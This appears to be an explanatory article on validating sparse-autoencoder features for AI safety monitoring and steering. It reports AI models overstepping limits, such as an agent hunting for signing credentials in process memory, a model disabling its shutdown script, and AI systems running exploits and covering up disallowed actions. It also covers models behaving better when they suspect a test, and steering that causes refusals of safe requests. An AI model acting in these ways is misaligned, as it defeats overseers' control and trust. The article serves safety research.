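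The SAEs scored well on the usual measures. Averaged over the layers of the 4B model, they left 11.0% of the variance unexplained and had 0.6% dead features. But these figures apply to every SAE method in the table, and the rate of harmful answers ranged from 26.3% to 78.4% among the four methods that chose features deliberately. A developer could not have predicted a method's result from the quality of the SAEs.

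Ding and colleagues also trained SAEs on the 2B version of the model, with slightly better figures of 9.5% unexplained variance and 0.3% dead features. With REINS, harmful answers fell to a similar level, 24.8%, but there were fewer refusals (43.9%) and more unusable outputs (12.8%). This is only weak evidence against using the quality figures to predict how well steering works, because the language models differ too. The experiment also doesn't show whether REINS would fail with a bad SAE. Testing that would require training good and bad SAEs on one model and steering with the same method.

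REINS also affected harmless requests. Refusals of safe requests that resembled harmful ones rose from 3.7% to 22.3%, and the score on a test of open-ended conversation fell from 7.25 to 3.15 out of 10. The researchers mostly fixed this by steering only when the features active on the prompt resembled those for harmful prompts, which brought refusals of safe requests down to 4.7%. The intervention then depends on a detector, which recognised 99.3% of the harmful test prompts, but these were of the same kind as the prompts used to set it up.

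### Amplifying an "unsafe code" feature led to refusals

Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview in a case where the model had taken excessive steps to complete a task. A user had asked it to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed change, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had done so before. The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired intermittently, and most strongly when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

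Anthropic reran the case while adding or subtracting the feature's decoder direction. The model searched for credentials less when Anthropic subtracted the direction, as one would expect, and pursued the task by ordinary means. It also searched less when Anthropic added the direction, because it more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

In some other cases, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and stronger amplification then led to refusals. Both effects appeared at steering strengths well below those that made the output incoherent. Anthropic therefore thinks such features combine an action with a negative connotation. A small increase may make the action more salient, while a large one triggers refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted", which supports this interpretation.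 But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so the feature is far from being an emotion direction.

A developer therefore can't tell from a feature's label whether to amplify or suppress it. Suppressing "unsafe code" worked as a safety measure in the credentials case, but elsewhere it might remove the signal that makes the model refuse.

Anthropic also tested how a large set of directions affected destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The set included SAE features, but the groups with reliable effects were emotion and persona vectors, which the researchers built by contrasting texts or prompts. The effects would have been hard to predict from the vectors' labels. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

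### Why one validation is not enough

Let B(x) be the model's tendency to take some unsafe action, given the activation x. For moderate strengths, the effect of adding λd is roughly

B(x + λd) − B(x) ≈ λ s + ½ λ² c

where s is the slope of B along d and c is its curvature. The SAE supplies only d. The slope and curvature depend on the text and on how later layers use the direction.

For example, with the invented values s = 0.6 and c = −0.4, steering at λ = 1 raises the tendency by 0.4. The effect peaks at λ = 1.5, disappears at λ = 3 and is −0.8 at λ = 4. A developer with accurate measurements would therefore conclude that the feature promotes the action if they tested only λ = 1, or that it prevents the action if they tested only λ = 4.

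Further training can change s and c even if d stays the same. For example, if later layers start to suppress the action when the feature fires, s might fall from 0.6 to −0.2. Amplifying the feature would then reduce the action at every positive strength. The feature could still fire on the same texts, so rechecking its label would not reveal the change.

Features' effects changed during Mythos Preview's post-training, and Anthropic found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in how strongly it fired. So a developer who sees a "rule-breaking" feature become more active can't conclude that training has made rule-breaking more likely. In some cases, Anthropic learned more by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour.

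A steering result is evidence only about the model snapshot, kinds of task and steering strengths tested. The Mythos Preview results come from early versions of the model and may not describe the final one. To reuse a feature after more training, a developer would have to repeat the steering test on the new snapshot, at several strengths in both directions.

### Interventions that do point to a cause

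Some interventions have given better evidence of what drives a behaviour, including those used to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that features for personas, the kinds of character a model can take on, control this misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that single features of this sort control it in both directions, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between the features and the behaviour.

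A feature found by studying a model that already misbehaves could describe what the training produced rather than what it built on. The 2026 paper therefore extracts a persona subspace, a small set of directions, before any misaligned version of the model exists. It then compares the effects of intervening on that subspace with the effects of intervening on random subspaces of the same size. Without this comparison, any sufficiently large edit might seem to confirm the hypothesis.

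Anthropic used similar controls to study whether Mythos Preview behaves well partly because it suspects a test. The researchers built three vectors from pairs of prompts that differed in whether an AI agent recognised a test, whether someone was monitoring it, and whether it behaved differently when observed. They subtracted each vector from the model's activations during simulated audits. As controls, they subtracted vectors built from harmless contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it. Each subtracted vector was a tenth as long as the average activation, about the most they could subtract before the model's output became strange.

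Subtracting the evaluation vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most. Effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 on that measure. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. The control vectors had smaller or nonsignificant effects, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the increase. Anthropic had found a similar pattern in earlier Claude models.

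The vectors could still contain general caution as well as suspicion of a test, because prompts about tests and monitoring may evoke both. Subtracting the caution would make a model more compliant with harmful requests whether or not it suspected a test. Vectors from prompts that differ in caution but don't mention tests would be a closer control than vectors from prompts about trains.

This experiment also didn't need an SAE, since Anthropic knew which concept it wanted and could write the prompts. An SAE feature for evaluation awareness would improve on the contrastive vector if its effect were more specific, or if it revealed a kind of suspicion that nobody had thought to write prompts about. Subtracting each separately from the same model in the same audits would test whether the feature's effect is more specific.

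## What to require before relying on a dictionary

No laboratory, standards body or regulator appears to have set a minimum score that an SAE must reach before a developer can cite its features as evidence about safety. Researchers have published advice on testing dictionaries, but much of it is for people who design SAEs. A developer who relies on a feature also needs to know how often it will be wrong, which requires enough labelled cases to measure its errors and an estimate of how common the misbehaviour is.

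### Why there is no pass mark

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks on AI from 2019 to early 2026. Such documents increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape human control, but they can be vague about what counts as evidence. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, but it sets no threshold for how faithful an interpretation must be and names no method for checking it. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a heat map of the words that influenced an answer would technically comply.

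Researchers have not agreed on a threshold either. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote in a comment thread on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". In the same thread, Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 dictionary, suggested judging SAEs by explanations as well as by reconstruction. An explanation should be necessary and sufficient, meaning that the feature fires whenever the explanation applies and at no other time. Gao gave no figure for how close a dictionary should come to this standard.

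At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team still had no figure for the reconstruction error an SAE needs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) ask what that figure should be and how anyone would use it to tell what the SAE can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

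A universal pass mark would probably be a mistake, because some layers are harder to reconstruct than others at any dictionary width, and a missing feature for a rare concept barely changes an average score. It makes more sense for a developer to first decide how often an alarm may fail, given the harm a failure could do, and then collect enough cases to test whether the alarm meets that limit.

### What researchers recommend

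Ghosh and colleagues recommend matching the training budget to the SAE's purpose and backing any claim about individual features with a reproducibility check. A developer who says that a model has "a deception feature" should therefore train the SAE again and report how similar the closest feature in the new run is to the original.

Korznikov and colleagues offer a four-step check for anyone who cites standard scores as evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features:

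1. Train the three partly random baselines (frozen decoder, frozen encoder and soft-frozen decoder) with the same data and settings as the SAE.
2. Score all four on the measures cited as evidence.
3. Use several training seeds where feasible, to confirm that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

For a small language model, this takes little compute. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training the SAE and its three baselines three times each would take about six days on the same GPU.

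The Llama-3-8B results show why it helps to use several seeds and judge the difference on each metric separately. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE had an explained variance of 0.805, compared with 0.699 for the soft-frozen version, and neither figure varied noticeably between seeds. The single-feature probing scores were 0.766 and 0.752, with standard deviations of about 0.04, which is larger than the difference between them. A developer could conclude that full training improved reconstruction, but could not cite the probing score as evidence that the fully trained SAE had learned more than the soft-frozen version.

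A baseline can also fail, which makes the SAE look good by comparison. For the frozen decoder baseline, the protocol recommends random directions that match how the activations vary. With BatchTopK on Llama, these directions strengthened the baseline, raising its explained variance from 0.268 to 0.426. With JumpReLU, they produced a baseline SAE that explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on the probing test. Random directions spread evenly gave an explained variance of 0.291 and a probing score of 0.685 in the JumpReLU case. A developer should therefore try both kinds and compare the SAE with the stronger baseline.

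Barez and colleagues list instability between seeds among the failure modes of SAEs, and false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. They also point to recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. "This feature fires in at least 90% of a new set of deceptive transcripts" is much easier to falsify than "This model has a deception feature", and another team can repeat the test.

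Seth and Sankarapu evaluate the safety claim rather than the tool. They call a claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the inference from the measurement to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. In their view, behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during tests produces the same results as one with no hidden objective.

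Seth and Sankarapu also want outside evaluators to receive linear probes, comparisons of the model before and after training, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see what changes. They do not list SAE features. Independent evaluators would need access to weights, activations and labelled test data, and Seth and Sankarapu say evaluators did not have this access under existing rules.

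A search of SAE features has the same weakness if the dictionary lacks a feature for the hidden objective. Evidence from inside a model therefore supports a claim that the model has no hidden objective only if someone has shown that the method finds such an objective when it is there.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

The table below is a proposal, not a published standard. It sets out what a developer could show before claiming that a concept X is present because a feature fired, that X is absent because no feature fired, that a feature causes a behaviour, or that a dictionary lists everything that matters.

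| Evidence | Presence | Absence | Cause | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary health | Firing threshold suits the monitored text | Same, plus good reconstruction of cases with X | Small reconstruction error on the task | Enough live features for concepts as rare as X |
| Random baselines | Beats the best feature from the same search in a frozen-encoder SAE | Same | Beats random directions of the same length | Covers more of an outside list of concepts than a frozen SAE |
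| Repeat runs | Needed if the claim is that the feature is the model's own concept | Detectors from several runs agree on cases with X | Needed if the claim goes beyond this one direction | Search covers several dictionaries |
| Held-out examples | Precision, with near misses included | Recall for each kind of case | Effect on tasks not used to choose the feature | Share of an outside list of concepts found |
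| Linear probe | Feature does as well, or no data could train a probe | Probe finds no X where the feature is silent | Feature does as well as a difference vector and a prompt | Probe finds no X in the error that is missing from the reconstruction |
| Causal tests | Needed if the claim is that the model uses X | Needed to confirm that staged cases contain X | Several strengths, both directions, with controls | Behaviour survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
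| After a model update | Measure precision again | Measure recall again | Repeat the steering tests | Repeat the search, and retrain if reconstruction is worse |

Dictionary health comes first because it takes the least work to check, but the check can only rule a dictionary out. There is little point in measuring the recall of an SAE's "deception" feature if the SAE reconstructs deceptive transcripts much worse than similar honest ones. Even if it reconstructs both well, the developer learns nothing about that feature from the check.

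Showing that X is absent is harder than showing that it is present, because the developer needs many cases that certainly contain X. Staged cases may not qualify. A model instructed to deceive someone may represent the task as role-play, and a feature for sincere deception should then stay inactive. Causal tests can help check a staged case. If removing a candidate direction for deception stops the deceptive answer but doesn't affect ordinary role-play, the case is more likely to involve sincere deception.

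A feature does not have to beat a linear probe in every case. If a probe detects the behaviour better, the developer can use the probe. The feature is still useful where it catches cases the probe misses, or where no available data isolates the concept. Individual neurons are another useful comparison, because Shone and Dunlap found that they steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. A steering result with an SAE feature is therefore not enough to justify training the dictionary.

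After a model update, a developer needs about 435 positive cases from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 95% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level. A team that reruns 50 old cases and sees no change has learned very little about whether recall fell. Old transcripts may also be a poor test of the new model, which might misbehave in ways the old one never did.

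### How many cases an alarm needs to catch

Suppose an alarm catches every one of n independent cases of misbehaviour. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this perfect result would be (1 − m)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Cases, all caught | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
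| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 cases raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and a developer would need about 470 cases with only one miss to bring it back to 1%.

The formula requires independent cases, and staged cases often aren't. Suppose a developer writes ten scenarios and generates 30 transcripts from each. If transcripts from the same scenario tend to pass or fail together, the test may provide little more information than ten independent cases would, and the bound for ten cases is 26%.

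The bound also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour in the test, and the miss rate for any other kind could be 100%. Because of absorption, an overall miss rate of 1% could come from missing every case of a kind that makes up 1% of the total. If the 300 cases consist of 30 of each of ten kinds, the developer can say only that the miss rate for any particular kind is probably below 9.5%.

The developer must also fix the alarm's feature and threshold, then test them on cases that played no part in choosing either. A feature that misses 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. If a developer tries 20 such features on the same 300 cases, and their misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. That score then comes partly from trying many features.

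These requirements turn the vague statement "we monitored the deception features and found no problem" into one that others can check. A developer might claim that, for a given model snapshot and threshold, the alarm catches at least 90% of each of five named kinds of deception in coding tasks. If the alarm catches all 29 of 29 independent cases of one kind, that supports the claim for that kind at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident about all five, the developer could test each kind at 99% confidence, which takes 44 cases per kind with no misses, or 220 in total.

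Finding natural cases is the main obstacle. If a model misbehaves in one transcript out of 10,000, someone would have to examine about 3 million transcripts to find 300 cases. Developers will therefore mostly use staged cases or models trained to misbehave, and a bound from those cases holds for real deployments only if the feature responds the same way to natural cases. Even a few natural cases help test this. If a feature catches all 300 staged cases but misses three of the first five natural ones, it is responding partly to the staging.

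### Most alarms about rare misbehaviour are false

An alarm can catch nearly every case and still be wrong almost every time it goes off. Suppose it flags 1% of transcripts, as a threshold at the 99th percentile would, and the model misbehaves in one transcript out of 10,000. In a million transcripts, there are 10,000 flags but only 100 real cases. At most 100 of the 10,000 flags can be correct, which is 1%. In general:

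share of flags that are correct = recall × frequency of misbehaviour / share of transcripts flagged

With a recall of 60%, only 0.6% of the flags are correct.

Strong benchmark results don't change this much. Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic concealment scenarios while flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 99% of deceptive responses would raise about 99 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones per million responses, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

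An alarm that catches all 100 cases in a million transcripts can raise only about 100 false alarms, a rate of 0.01%, if half of its alarms are to be correct. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms to show a rate this low. Ordinary transcripts are plentiful, but 30,000 of them would contain about three real cases, so a person has to read each flagged transcript before counting it as a false alarm.

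An alarm can be useful even if only 1% of its flags are correct. Reviewers can read 10,000 transcripts instead of a million, and each is 100 times as likely as an average transcript to contain misbehaviour. They can also run a second check on the flagged transcripts. If this check keeps 90% of the 100 real cases and 1% of the 9,900 false alarms, 90 real cases and 99 false alarms remain, so almost half of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the alarm. Unless someone has first read the transcript, a flag would still be a poor reason to block a user or to report publicly that a model had deceived someone.

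The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a transcript is free of misbehaviour. If the alarm has a recall of 60%, it misses 40 of the 100 real cases, which remain among the 990,000 transcripts it did not flag. An unflagged transcript therefore has a 1 in 24,750 chance of containing misbehaviour, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the check.

Checking more transcripts without finding an alarm may not strengthen a claim about the whole model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a 50% chance that the dictionary has a feature that would reveal it. If no transcript ever triggers an alarm, the chance of a hidden goal falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. More transcripts won't lower it further, because a dictionary without the right feature would miss the goal in all of them. To lower it, the developer has to become more confident that the dictionary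 would have revealed the goal, for example by training similar models with known hidden goals and checking whether the same method finds them.

### Recovery, performance or leads to follow

Researchers disagree about what must be shown about an SAE before its features count as evidence. On the most demanding view, the dictionary must recover the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues come close to this when they write that good benchmark scores may be necessary but are not sufficient to show that an SAE has learned a meaningful decomposition. The argument for a strict standard is that labelled examples cover only known cases. A developer can test a "deception" feature on known kinds of deception, but can only hope that, for a new kind, the feature still follows the model's concept of deception and not some surface cue.

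Nobody has a list of a real language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against, and theorists disagree on whether a unique list exists.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could check dictionaries against the neurons as a fixed reference, but they would also have less reason to train a dictionary. An alarm built on neurons would still need the same tests of recall as one built on a dictionary.

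Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind judge tools by their performance on proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen to track a real safety goal. They think they would have made faster progress in 2024 if they had measured SAEs this way instead of by reconstruction at a given sparsity. They also advise trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they never needed to look at its activations.

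Nanda and colleagues take their main example of useful interpretability from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0%, apparently because it was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simpler method, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

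The value of this standard depends on the chosen task. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to detect strategic deception.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects more broadly that interpretability methods need extra resources but have to compete with methods that don't look inside the model, so the research that survives is selected for performance rather than understanding. This is mainly an argument about how to fund research, and a developer choosing a monitor today still needs to know whether a simpler method catches more. But performance can't settle the choice when nobody can build the test, as with concealed intentions, for which developers rarely have reliable labels.

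The least demanding approach is to treat features as leads that other methods have to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with their natural language autoencoders. They present findings from their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 as case studies and check them with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. A misleading feature then wastes some of an investigator's time but doesn't become a false conclusion.

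Confirmation is stronger when it comes from a different kind of evidence. An SAE feature and a text description of the same activation could both reflect the topic of the conversation rather than the model's intentions. Changing the prompt and observing what the model does would be a better check.

Leads can't support an all-clear, because when no feature fires there is nothing to confirm. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

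The right standard depends on how a developer uses a feature. If the feature only helps choose which transcripts to read, it just needs to provide useful leads. If it triggers an alarm that blocks actions, or if a report relies on the alarm not going off, the developer needs measured error rates and a comparison with simpler methods. A claim that a dictionary contains every dangerous concept depends on the dictionary having recovered the model's features, which nobody can yet show for a language model.

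### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic has also moved toward judging interpretability by its near-term uses. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the interpretability team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

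One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Besides the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that the number of incidents to investigate is growing. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

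Despite the change, a research note in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still calls SAEs a valuable tool. But recovering the true concepts mattered most when the goal was full decomposition, and incident investigations need different evidence. Investigators already know what the model did, so the rarity of the behaviour matters less than it does for an alarm. They need to find out why the model did it, which requires precise labels and causal tests on the version of the model involved.

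An investigator who knows that a session went wrong may read too much into its features. With an L0 of 100, a session of 5,000 tokens contains about 500,000 feature activations, and an investigator who searches them for signs of guilt or secrecy will probably find some. Before citing such features as an explanation, the investigator should count how often they fire in similar sessions where nothing went wrong.
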